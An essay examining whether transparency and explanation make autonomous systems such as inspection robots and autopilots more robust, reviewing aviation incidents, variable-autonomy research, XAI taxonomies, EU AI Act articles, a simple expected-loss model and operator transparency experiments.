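# Robustness as a reason for transparency and explanation in autonomous systems

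## The claim that explanation makes systems more robust

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions over some period without a person deciding each one. Examples include warehouse robots, driverless cars and software agents that edit code. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably despite faults, unfamiliar conditions, human mistakes or attack. Designers and researchers often believe that an autonomous system becomes more robust when it shows people what it is doing and explains why, because people can then recover from its errors and better decide what to leave to it.

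Suppose a robot taking radiation readings in a nuclear plant stops in front of a narrow passage. Its remote operator, who has only a grainy camera picture to go on, can send a worker to clear the way, override the stop, or drive the robot through by hand. The right choice depends on why the robot stopped. If a fallen cable tray blocks the passage, somebody has to move it. If the laser scanner has registered a reflection off a wet floor as a solid object, an override does no harm, while clearing the way means sending someone into a radiation area needlessly. If the scanner has failed, the robot would move without detecting obstacles after an override, so the operator should drive it by hand.

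Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a similar case in which a rover patrolling a store of low-level radioactive waste detects an obstacle between two waypoints and diverts to a third. When the operator asks why, the rover answers that its sensors register an obstacle on the way and that it must not collide with obstacles, perhaps with a picture for the operator to check. The design routes all sensor data through the component that makes the decisions, so there is a record of what triggered the change of plan. They say they want explanations so that workers and regulators will trust the robot, but the operator could also use the picture to find a sensor error, for example if it shows that the obstacle is a puddle.

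Transparency is the degree to which people can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation is information, for a person or for another part of the system, about why the system acted or failed as it did. A screen that shows the robot's position and the word "stopped" offers some transparency but no explanation. Adding the line "scanner registers an object 40 cm high, camera finds none" gives the operator an explanation. It helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the stop. It may then improve the operator's situation awareness, the human-factors term for a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Error recovery is noticing a failure, finding its cause and returning to acceptable operation. If the engineers tested the scanner only on dry floors, the puddle is also a case of distribution shift, a difference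 between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides and does itself, ranging from remote control to full autonomy. Driving the robot by hand changes that level, and a robot whose level can change during operation has variable autonomy. Delegation means handing a task or decision to the machine or a person, or handing it back. An operator shows appropriate reliance by accepting the robot's stops when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong.

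### The argument in premises

1. Autonomous systems fail, sometimes in ways that their designers did not foresee.
2. The cost of a failure depends on what happens next. Someone has to notice it, find the cause, and repair it or take over.
3. Each of those steps takes information about the system's state and its reasons, and the person in charge often lacks it.
4. Transparency and explanation supply that information, accurately and in time to use it.
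5. So a system that supplies it will lose less through its failures than the same system without it.

The word "same" limits the conclusion. A plant owner could also spend the money on a better scanner, and the premises don't show that explaining failures is better than preventing them. The type of trouble also matters, because a broken sensor, an unfamiliar floor and a hostile intruder require different information.

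The success rates of the steps in premise 2 also multiply. In an invented example, an operator notices 90% of failures, finds the cause of half of those, and repairs 80% of the ones with a known cause, and so recovers from 36% of all failures. An explanation that raises correct diagnoses from 50% to 90% of noticed failures would raise recoveries to about 65%. If the operator noticed only 10% of failures, the same explanation would raise recoveries from 4% to about 7%. Explaining the cause therefore helps very little when the operator misses most failures. A failure is easy to notice if the robot stops, but not if it keeps driving with a dead scanner.

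### From the cockpit to shared control

The cognitive scientist Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used aviation to argue for something like premise 3. Critics at the time blamed accidents on "overautomation". Norman replied that the automatic equipment worked well under normal conditions but gave the crew too little feedback about what it was doing, so they were unprepared when it reached its limits.

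In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another case, from a report to NASA's aviation safety system, an autopilot kept a plane level while fuel poured out of one wing. The crew discovered the leak after the second officer mentioned that he was feeding all the engines from tank 2, but the gauge for tank 3 was dropping. The captain sent him to look at the wing, noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The plane then tended to roll. Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed the flying to the first officer instead. From the captain's point of view that would also be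 automation, but a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

The second officer's remark was enough to start the search, even though he could not explain why the gauge was falling. So the fuel leak supports showing people the state of a system more than it supports giving them reasons, at least for noticing a problem. It also counts against premise 4, because people can miss information that is in plain view. The autopilot turned the same wheel that the pilots used, and anyone in the cockpit could have seen the growing correction. When Norman took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel position again, even though he had read the report of the incident.

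This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Norman picked the cases, and none of them compares flights with and without better feedback. One case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain stopped responding, possibly because he was already dead, and the first officer, used to a captain who rarely answered, did not take over. The closest thing to a measurement in the paper is a United Airlines simulator study that the accident investigators cited, which also concerns a person failing to respond. Captains feigned a subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

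Norman also acknowledged that equipment that never failed would need no operator, and so no feedback. He noted that designers tend to leave feedback out because the automation functions without it, and that nobody knew how to provide it well, because a separate buzzer on every instrument irritates crews as much as it informs them. He wanted something closer to the chatter of an experienced crew, which would require a machine that could monitor its own monitoring. He later repeated the warning for automated cars, where he thought automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because the human supervisors grow complacent.

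By 2018 roboticists were applying the argument to shared autonomy, in which a robot capable of acting alone works with some human input. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) turns premise 3 into a specification by listing what an operator should learn from the robot: what it is doing and why, what it will do next, when and why it fails at particular actions, and how to correct errors.

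They describe two ways this could improve performance. First, operators misread situations that the interface does not present clearly. These misreadings contribute to many failures that count as human error, so a clearer interface "might" (their word) reduce them. Second, an operator with too much to watch should delegate some of the work, but will not do so without trusting the machine, and will not trust it without understanding it. They add that at high levels of autonomy, operators see the least of what is going on and the risk of trusting too much is greatest. The second argument is weaker, because delegating more work helps only if the machine does it better than the person would have, and an explanation that leads operators to trust a faulty machine makes performance worse. Experiments on reliance provide evidence about how often each happens.

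Research on variable autonomy concentrates on the moment of handover. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person who takes control must know where to look and how to deal with the problem quickly, so they need the right amount of information at the right time, in a form they understand immediately. The abstract of *Who's in charge here?*, a survey by Methnani and co-authors (2024), lists errors, conflicts over control, user frustration and eventual disuse as results of poor or untimely changes in the level of autonomy. It also finds that most of the literature on variable-autonomy robots overlooks transparency and explainability or leaves them implicit. The survey proposes asking what the team's mission is, who the stakeholder is, what that person needs to see or have explained, why, and how to provide it. For the inspection robot, the operator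 needs the cause of the stop within seconds, whereas the engineer who services the scanner can wait a day but wants the raw readings.

The abstract does not mention robustness, but errors and control conflicts are failures by any ordinary standard. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes an experiment in which operator and robot apparently kept switching the level of autonomy back and forth, and the struggle at times took up much of the operators' attention. *Mini-Review of Variable Autonomy for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), which covers nuclear decommissioning and other hazardous work, finds that many systems still struggle to balance autonomy with the operator's ability to intervene. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), on robots that take apart electric-car batteries, points to recent research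 that treats transparency and explainability as determining when to cede autonomy and when to reclaim it.

### Robustness among the other motives

Researchers who build explanations into robots usually give reasons other than robustness. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual agents and found four motives: helping people to teach a robot, increasing trust, supporting teamwork, and helping users to make good decisions, which they class as ethics. They treat robustness only as an outcome to measure, defined as avoiding failure during an interaction. Ten papers reported a positive effect on robustness, none reported a negative one, one found no significant effect, and three ran no statistical test. They conclude that explainability helps, "although not in all circumstances".

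The count somewhat overstates the support for the claim. The review's text includes a further null result that is missing from the table. The review also classes four of the ten positive papers as using people only as observers, who watched a robot or studied its plans. Robustness in such studies tends to mean that the observers read the robot's intent correctly. That may well help someone who later has to rescue the robot, but none of those studies included a rescue.

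One definition in the review does centre on failure. Wallkötter and colleagues credit Arnold and colleagues with defining explainability as a policy update that the robot gives the human to make costly or dangerous failures in joint work less likely. (A policy here is a rule for what to do in each situation.) But the work they cite is about suppliers' fact sheets for AI services, which makes it an unlikely source. The definition very probably comes from Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, who use almost the same words in the abstract of *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*.

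Their experiment had a person and a robot arm solve a colour version of Sudoku together. The software infers which incomplete understanding of the game best explains the person's moves, simulates how the game will end if nothing changes, and looks for the single missing fact that would help the person most. The robot then interrupts before the person places a losing colour. This method assumes that the robot understands the task fully and correctly, and that mistakes come from the person's incomplete understanding. In the wet floor case, by contrast, the machine is wrong and the person has to find that out. The definition closest to the robustness claim therefore fits only failures that begin with the human.

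In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) distinguishes eight purposes of transparency that are usually discussed together, according to who receives the explanation and who benefits from it. Four clearly serve robustness, by helping a developer debug the system, a user learn to predict what it will do in unforeseen conditions, an expert audit what went wrong in a crash, and testers check the system against safety standards. The other four are to let someone challenge a decision about credit or sentencing, to ease the public's fear of the technology, to keep a customer comfortable enough to continue using it, and to steer that customer towards an action such as a purchase. The last two benefit whoever deploys the system.

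An explanation can easily increase trust without making a system more robust. Weller recounts a 1978 study in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. They succeeded 60% of the time with a bare request and 94% of the time when they gave a real reason, that they were in a rush. When they said only that they had to make copies, which explained nothing, they still succeeded 93% of the time. People granting a small favour are not plant operators, but the result suggests that an operator may be comfortable with an explanation that contains nothing to act on.

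Fairness and accountability also differ from robustness in that they can give people a claim to reasons whether or not a system has malfunctioned. Methnani and colleagues describe how Apple Card applicants complained that the card's algorithm gave husbands far higher credit limits than their wives, and how Apple's staff could tell them only that an algorithm had decided. New York's financial regulator did not conclude that there had been unlawful discrimination, but it still faulted the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Although the applicants had complained about fairness, the regulator's criticism concerned accountability, which is a matter of who must answer for a decision.

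Weller treats explanation as a way to diagnose a lack of robustness. Explanations of individual decisions can reveal that an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies in tests is responding to snow in the background. The explanation does not itself make the classifier more robust, because a developer still has to act on it. Weller also warns against treating transparency as an end in itself. If a driverless car passes demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare in practice, he thinks it may make sense to go ahead without fully understanding how it works, and he would rather see effort go directly into safety where that saves more lives. He is disputing how much the premises of the robustness argument matter to a designer with a limited budget, not whether they are true.

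Methnani and colleagues favour transparency and say it helps users judge when to trust a system, and so operate it more safely. But they write that on its own it provides "no guarantee of accountability, robustness, or the observation of good practices". They class technical robustness under responsibility, as work for the people who build and run the system. Their discussion of handovers suggests why no guarantee is possible. The person receiving control has to be capable, available and authorised to use it, but may not respond to the request, and too much detail can reduce situation awareness. For example, an accurate message that the inspection robot's scanner has failed doesn't help the robot while its operator is busy with another alarm.

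## Kinds of robustness and where an explanation could act

A system can be robust against one kind of trouble and fragile against another. A robot with two laser scanners can keep working if one fails, but both will misread a wet floor. This section separates five kinds of trouble because they differ in who could use an explanation and how soon that person needs it. The grouping is provisional and combines categories from several sources.

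### Five kinds of trouble

Faults and execution errors occur when a part breaks or an action fails, such as when a wheel motor overheats or a gripper drops a sample. The operator needs to know the cause within seconds or minutes, while there is still time to repair the fault or take over. The system can also use the explanation. A planning program that receives only "action failed" may well repeat the same grasp, but one that receives "object slipped" can respond by gripping harder.

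Distribution shift can occur without any fault in the robot, and the robot's outputs may look as confident as usual. The operator would want a warning when the robot enters unfamiliar conditions, such as wet floors, before it does damage. A developer can use the same information weeks later to add those conditions to the tests.

Wrong allocation means that the machine is doing something the person would do better, or the reverse. It includes conflicts over control, like the one in the remote-control experiment. An operator can use an explanation beforehand to decide what to leave to the machine, and at the handover to learn what state the task is in.

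A design flaw that testing missed differs from a fault because the system works as its designers built it. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow had no broken parts. An operator can do little about such a flaw except stop using the system. A developer can correct the data or the model, preferably before release, and an investigator can trace the flaw after an accident. Both can usually wait longer for an explanation than an operator can, but they need more detail, and the investigator depends on records that the system saved at the time.

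An attacker may cause a failure deliberately, for example by sticking reflective tape to the floor so that the scanner registers obstacles everywhere. The operator has to recognise during the attack that the readings are false, and the developer has to fix the vulnerability afterwards. The attacker may also read the explanations and learn what the scanner gets wrong.

These kinds overlap. The puddle in the nuclear plant is a distribution shift for the robot, but it also exposes a design flaw, because the engineer tested only on dry floors. If an intruder poured the water, it is also an attack. The operator would probably respond the same way in all three cases for the first minute, but the lasting remedy is a wider set of tests for the design flaw and a better lock for the attack.

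### What people want from explanations

Explainable AI is the field that develops ways to make AI systems understandable to people. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) collected more than 100 publications that call explainability indispensable for some goal. They sorted the goals into 29 types and matched each to the people most likely to hold it: users, developers, deployers (who decide where to use a system), affected parties and regulators. When a publication did not say whose goal it was, they mostly used common sense to decide.

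Robustness is one of the 29 goals. They assign it to developers and give resistance to adversarial manipulation as the example. They cite four sources for it, compared with more than 70 for trust, and all four seem to assert the benefit without testing it. But much of robustness in the broader sense appears in their list under other names. Debugging has 29 sources, three of which tested the claim. Verification, meaning a check that the system does what it should, has 13, and keeping human control has 11. The category of design flaws comes from debugging and verification. The goal closest to coping with distribution shift is making a learned model transferable to other contexts, which has only three sources.

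Langer and colleagues also describe how an explanation works. A method produces information, the information improves a person's understanding, and that understanding brings the goal closer. Context affects how well the last two steps go. A planning program that reads its own error message does not fit this sequence, because no person has to understand anything, yet this may be one of the more direct ways for an explanation to repair a failure. Accident investigators are not among the five groups either, although regulators come close, since they want to know who is to blame for a mistake.

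The paper's most useful distinction is between knowing whether a system has a property and the system having it. For any goal, explanations can help people learn whether a system meets it, but they do not always help the system meet it. If an explanation reveals that a system violates an ethical principle, the violation continues until somebody changes the system. Explanations can improve usability directly, however, because a system becomes somewhat more usable once its user knows more about it.

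Whether robustness resembles ethics or usability in this respect depends on whether one counts the operator as part of the system or only the robot. If the operator is included, an explanation that leads to a correct override immediately makes the system more robust. Otherwise, the explanation doesn't make the system more robust until a developer acts on it. Langer and colleagues have the developer in mind when they write that someone who can imagine where a system might fail can most likely make it more robust.

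Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, object that lists like this one (which Hermanns co-wrote) don't show which goals depend on which others. They classify each goal by what it is about, what purpose it serves and how one would justify it. They also warn that people often confuse a property of the system, such as safety, with the means of checking it.

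The taxonomy lists the robustness of the AI system and the robustness of the explanation separately. An explanation is robust if small changes in the input do not change it substantially. If the light in the plant dims slightly and the stated cause of the stop changes from "cable tray" to "reflection", the operator has no good reason to act on either explanation. The taxonomy also has an entry for monitoring, which includes watching for distribution shift, and the category of distribution shift used here comes from that entry.

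Zhang and colleagues derive concrete research tasks from such goals. They map what a goal depends on, check which parts existing techniques can deliver, and turn the gaps into tasks. They do this for two roles. The first is a human overseer, who has to reject malicious inputs and correct errors as they happen, and so needs an explanation in time to intervene. The second is a legal auditor, who decides whether a system may go on the market and needs enough evidence to justify that verdict, often across organisations and over a longer period.

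For the overseer, they find that the available techniques may conflict. Most of the goals rely on attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input mattered, but advice on what to do comes more naturally from methods built on concepts that a person can name. For the inspection robot, an attribution method might highlight a patch of the camera image, whereas a concept method might output "solid object", which the operator could correct to "reflection".

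Zhang and colleagues' diagram for the overseer is hard to accept if taken literally. It shows the system's resilience depending on its robustness, which depends on the robustness of the explanations, but a second scanner of a different type would make the robot more robust without explaining anything. They do say that the arrows mark prerequisites rather than strict causes, that the diagrams rest on their own judgement, and that they have not validated the framework on a large scale. They also write that engineers already have well-defined ways of building resilience without explanations, and that what explanations could add is largely unexplored.

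### Three separate duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, deals with transparency, human oversight and robustness in three consecutive articles. All three apply to systems that the law classes as high-risk. *Article 13*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. (A deployer in the Act is whoever uses the system in their work.)

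The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its capacities and limitations, and can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Of the three articles, Article 14 comes closest to the robustness argument, because it requires information so that somebody can catch a failure. Its warning about over-reliance also covers part of wrong allocation. The category of control conflicts comes from the research on variable autonomy.

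*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's text, covers robustness. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. A separate paragraph deals with attacks, such as tampering with the training data or feeding the system inputs designed to cause a mistake. The categories of faults and attacks come from these two paragraphs.

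The article lists redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as means of achieving robustness, but does not mention explanation. Providers are therefore expected to build robustness into the system and also to equip people to catch failures. They could not offer a good explanation screen in place of a fail-safe. However, it remains unclear how much robustness is enough. The aai-institute's engineering guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define robustness.

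None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

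Articles 13 to 15 will not apply directly to most robots, because the same regulation moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An inspection robot would come under them if its AI is a safety component or if the whole robot counts as a high-risk AI system.

### A simple model of recovery

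A short formula adds costs to the chain of noticing, diagnosis and repair, and shows when an explanation would reduce losses:

Expected loss = p·L·(1 − d·g·r) + C

Here p is the chance that a failure occurs during a task, and L is the resulting loss if nobody recovers from it. The chance that somebody notices the failure in time is d, the chance that they then find the cause is g, and the chance that the repair works is r. The product d·g·r is the share of failures that end in recovery. C is the cost per task of producing and reading explanations and handling false alarms.

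In an invented example, a failure occurs in 5% of tasks and causes a loss of 100 units. Operators notice 60% of failures in time, find the cause of half of those, and succeed with 90% of the repairs. They therefore recover from 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of failures, and with C at zero the expected loss is 5 × 0.73 = 3.65 units per task. If an explanation raises correct diagnoses from 50% to 80%, operators recover from about 43% of failures and the expected loss falls to 2.84 units.

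But suppose the explanation also makes operators less watchful, perhaps because a plausible account of each movement gives them less reason to check the camera. If they notice only 35% of failures instead of 60%, they recover from about 25%, and the loss is 3.74. That is slightly worse than with no explanation, even though the operators are much better at diagnosing the failures they do notice. They would need to notice 37.5% of failures to break even. Experiments on noticing errors are needed to determine whether explanations have this side effect.

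The cost C can also cancel the benefit. If the share of failures noticed stays at 60%, the better diagnosis saves 0.81 units per task, so the explanation is worth having only if C is less than that. An operator who reads a running commentary incurs this cost on every task, although only one task in 20 goes wrong. If failures were ten times rarer, the saving would shrink to 0.08 units. A designer could save money by producing explanations only after an alarm, but those explanations would not help anyone notice a failure that set off no alarm.

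An alternative is to prevent more failures. By the formula, a better scanner that cut the failure rate from 5% to 3.9% would bring the loss down to the same 2.84 without any explanation.

The formula treats noticing, diagnosis and repair as independent, so that one can estimate each rate separately and multiply them. In practice, failures that are easy to notice may also be easy to diagnose. For example, half of all failures might be easy, with operators noticing 90% and diagnosing 90% of those they notice, and half might be hard, with rates of 30% and 10%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but operators now recover from about 38% of failures rather than 27%, and the loss is 3.11. If the two diagnosis rates are swapped, so that the failures operators notice most often are the hardest to diagnose, recoveries fall to 16% and the loss rises to 4.19. A designer who knows only the averages could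 therefore be wrong about the loss by more than half a unit in either direction, which is most of the reduction expected from the explanation.

The model also assumes that nobody can recover without finding the cause. This is often false, since restarting a machine clears some faults that nobody understands, and a backup scanner can take over without anyone diagnosing the first. Where such remedies work, a diagnosis is worth less than the formula implies. The model also treats recovery as all or nothing, so it gives no value to limiting the damage. It counts the time a diagnosis takes only indirectly, as a lower chance that the repair works.

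Finally, the model holds p and L fixed, which is reasonable for a fault or an unfamiliar floor, where the explanation arrives after the trouble has started. Holding p fixed is wrong for design flaws, because a developer who understands the flaw can lower p for every later task and every copy of the robot, so one good explanation may be worth far more than 0.81 units. In an attack, p can rise if the attacker learns from the explanations what works. Decisions about allocation change both p and L, because a person and a machine fail at different rates and in different ways, so these decisions need a calculation that compares them.

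## Noticing that something has gone wrong

A supervisor who has watched a machine work correctly for months has little reason to keep watching it. The more reliable the automation, the less attention its operator pays to it, and the less the operator knows about its state when it fails. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "automation conundrum", citing the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley.

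This drift can be reasonable. If the inspection robot makes one wrong move in a hundred, an operator who approves every move without looking is right 99% of the time. An operator who checks every move and catches every bad one, but wrongly overrides 2% of the good ones, makes about twice as many mistakes. Checking is worthwhile only because a missed failure can do far more harm than a needless override, but an operator may go months without seeing a failure.

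In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Automation helps people while it is correct and hurts them when it fails. Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from novices in laboratories, and researchers dispute how far it holds for qualified operators in realistic simulators.

Endsley treats the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting) as steps that build on one another. The robot's operator might see that the scanner reading has not changed for a minute, realise that the scanner has frozen, and foresee that the robot will hit the next thing in its path. An operator who never looks at the reading cannot realise that the scanner has frozen or foresee the collision.

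Watching a display doesn't help operators if it leaves out the thing that failed. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as its example. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made it easier for pilots to climb too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down whenever a sensor registered too steep a climb. In both crashes the sensor was faulty, and the pilots struggled against MCAS. They could tell that the nose was dropping, but nothing in the cockpit showed that software was responsible. Boeing had considered a warning light for MCAS failures but then merged it with the warning for another system.

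Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should display everything. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. Boeing's mistake was to hide a function that could fail and that the pilots would then have to override.

### Three levels of information

The best-known proposal for what to display is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It adapts Endsley's three parts into three levels of information about an autonomous agent, meant to help an operator decide whether to intervene.

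Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For the inspection robot, that might be "driving to waypoint 4 through the left passage, scanner on". An operator who knows that waypoint 4 is on the right can see at once that something is wrong.

Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as "right passage blocked, according to the scanner". An operator who reads this and has just seen a worker walk through the right passage has reason to doubt the scanner.

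Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction, for example "arrival in two minutes, less certain because the floor is wet". The operator can compare this prediction with what happens. If the robot has not arrived after five minutes, the operator can tell that something has gone wrong without understanding how the robot plans its route. The reason given for the uncertainty also suggests where to look for the cause.

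An operator does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They do not expect transparency always to raise trust, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They want people to accept correct output and override incorrect output more often. They expect the extra information to give operators more to read, although the machine can save them some work by calculating the odds of success itself.

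They distinguish errors of omission, in which the operator overlooks a failure because no alert pointed to it, from errors of commission, in which the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. The frozen scanner makes errors of omission more likely. Most experiments on the three levels measure errors of commission, because participants judge one recommendation after another.

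### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reported the most encouraging result. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

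At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level added the agent's uncertainty, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the rates used for the first two columns below. The last column combines them, weighted to reflect that five in eight recommendations were correct.

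| What participants saw | Accepted a correct plan | Rejected a wrong plan | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants accepted 45% of the wrong recommendations when they saw only the plan, and 19% when they also saw reasons and uncertainty. The extra information didn't slow their decisions, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. Reasons accounted for almost all of the improvement in accepting good plans, but uncertainty helped people reject bad ones at least as much as reasons did.

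The task suited explanations well. Participants had information that the agent lacked, so they could see what was missing from a list of the factors behind its plan. The explanations were always accurate, and the agent was wrong three times in eight, so participants had reason to keep checking its plans. The experiment therefore shows that explanations help people judge advice they are already examining, but not that they would help an operator notice a rare failure after a month without any.

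In a similar experiment, described in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and co-authors gave all participants the agent's reasons, then added the projected success of each plan, and then the agent's uncertainty. They reported that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, although users seemed to find it harder to use. Bhaskara notes that participants accepted correct plans most often with the fullest display, but that the publication gives no statistics to show whether the difference could be due to chance.

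A third experiment, by Wright and co-authors, suggests that adding detail to an explanation can undo most of its benefit. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering radio messages and watching for threats, and an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it. According to Bhaskara, the group that saw the reason without the report's age accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the others.

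The age of a report is relevant, and an experienced commander would probably ask for it. But the display did not show what followed from a report being an hour old. Wright and co-authors thought adding the age made the situation more ambiguous for participants.

The group that caught the most errors also reported the least trust in the agent and gave its interface the lowest usability scores. A designer who had compared the three displays using only a satisfaction questionnaire would have rejected the one that helped people catch the most errors. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only feelings. *Information vs situation* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 206 licensed drivers considered a simulated autonomous car with either a sparse or a detailed interface. The amount of information significantly affected their trust and comfort, but nobody had to detect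 an error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detailed interface would make the car safer.

### What the reviews make of it

Bhaskara found only five studies that had compared levels of transparency by 2017, including the three above. Participants generally performed better when they saw an agent's reasoning. Further information sometimes helped, as in the Mercado experiment, and sometimes hurt performance. In a route-planning task, for example, participants who also saw the agent's predictions used more fuel than those who saw only its reasons.

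Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, which is supposed to link the display to better decisions. Selkowitz and co-authors had participants monitor a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They paused the simulation whenever the robot met an obstacle and asked what it was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants who saw reasons and predicted outcomes were better at understanding the robot's reasoning and projecting what would happen than those who saw reasons without predictions. The display made no difference to how well they knew the robot's current status. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

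Skraaning and colleagues re-examined this literature in 2020 and judged that the evidence did not validate the three-level model. They considered the effects on situation awareness small, and cited a newer experiment in which Guznov and co-authors found none. They thought the evidence for better task performance and trust was somewhat stronger. They also found that researchers had built the levels differently across interfaces, sometimes even within the same laboratory, so "level 2" might not mean the same thing in two experiments. They wanted more experiments with a baseline condition.

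This is a fair criticism of the model as a design rule. If two displays at the same level can have opposite effects, a designer cannot use the level to decide what to build. The criticism is less damaging to the general idea that some information about an agent's reasons helps people catch its errors. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) also found that greater transparency made people use automated advice more accurately.

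### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Most of these experiments used simplified tasks that participants learned for the study. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

The first two experiments concerned automation of single components, such as a controller that regulates a valve or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. Crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole operating procedures on its own, and crews did not benefit from separate displays showing what it was doing.

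Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that the principle carries over to automation that acts as an agent. This matters for autonomous systems because a robot that plans its own route resembles the procedure software more than the valve controller. But the third experiment differed from the others in at least two ways, since the automation did more and the information about it appeared on dedicated displays. Operators already watching a valve will see a status mark next to it, whereas they must divide their attention between the plant and a separate screen. The results do not establish which difference was responsible for the lost benefit. If it was the separate screen, better placement might restore the benefit.

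### When an explanation frees people to look elsewhere

An operator usually has other work to do, and an explanation may affect how they divide their attention. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested this with 60 participants. Each participant played Snake on a laptop while a small robot drove across a large illustrated map for about a minute. They also had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square. Everyone saw three maps, and the robot made an early error on one, a late error on another and none on the third.

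Half of the participants received one extra sentence of explanation. On the space map, for example, they learned that the robot was programmed to avoid comets, and that they should press the button if it hit one anyway. The others learned only that they should press the button if it hit a comet.

Rosenthal and Carter treated activity in the game as a sign that people were willing to leave the robot alone. On the first two maps, participants given the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often, but the difference disappeared by the third. This change across maps was statistically significant (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for losses), but the differences on individual maps were not. The explanation had no significant effect on how quickly people reported the robot's errors, and almost everyone reported them quickly and accurately.

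So the explanation seems to have shifted some attention from the robot to the game without measurably worsening error detection. This is encouraging, given the worry that explanations make operators less watchful and so cancel the gain from better diagnosis. But the task was too easy to rule this out. The participants knew exactly which error to look for, it happened at most once a minute, and they could spot it with a glance at the map. Looking away could harm detection much more when a supervisor has to recognise an unfamiliar failure in the sixth hour of a shift.

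Perhaps more usefully, being told the robot's goal also made participants more inclined to say, after an error, that it was malfunctioning. Without knowing the goal, people have no clear reason to see driving over a comet as an error. Level 1 information may therefore help people recognise a failure even when it does not help them notice the event sooner.

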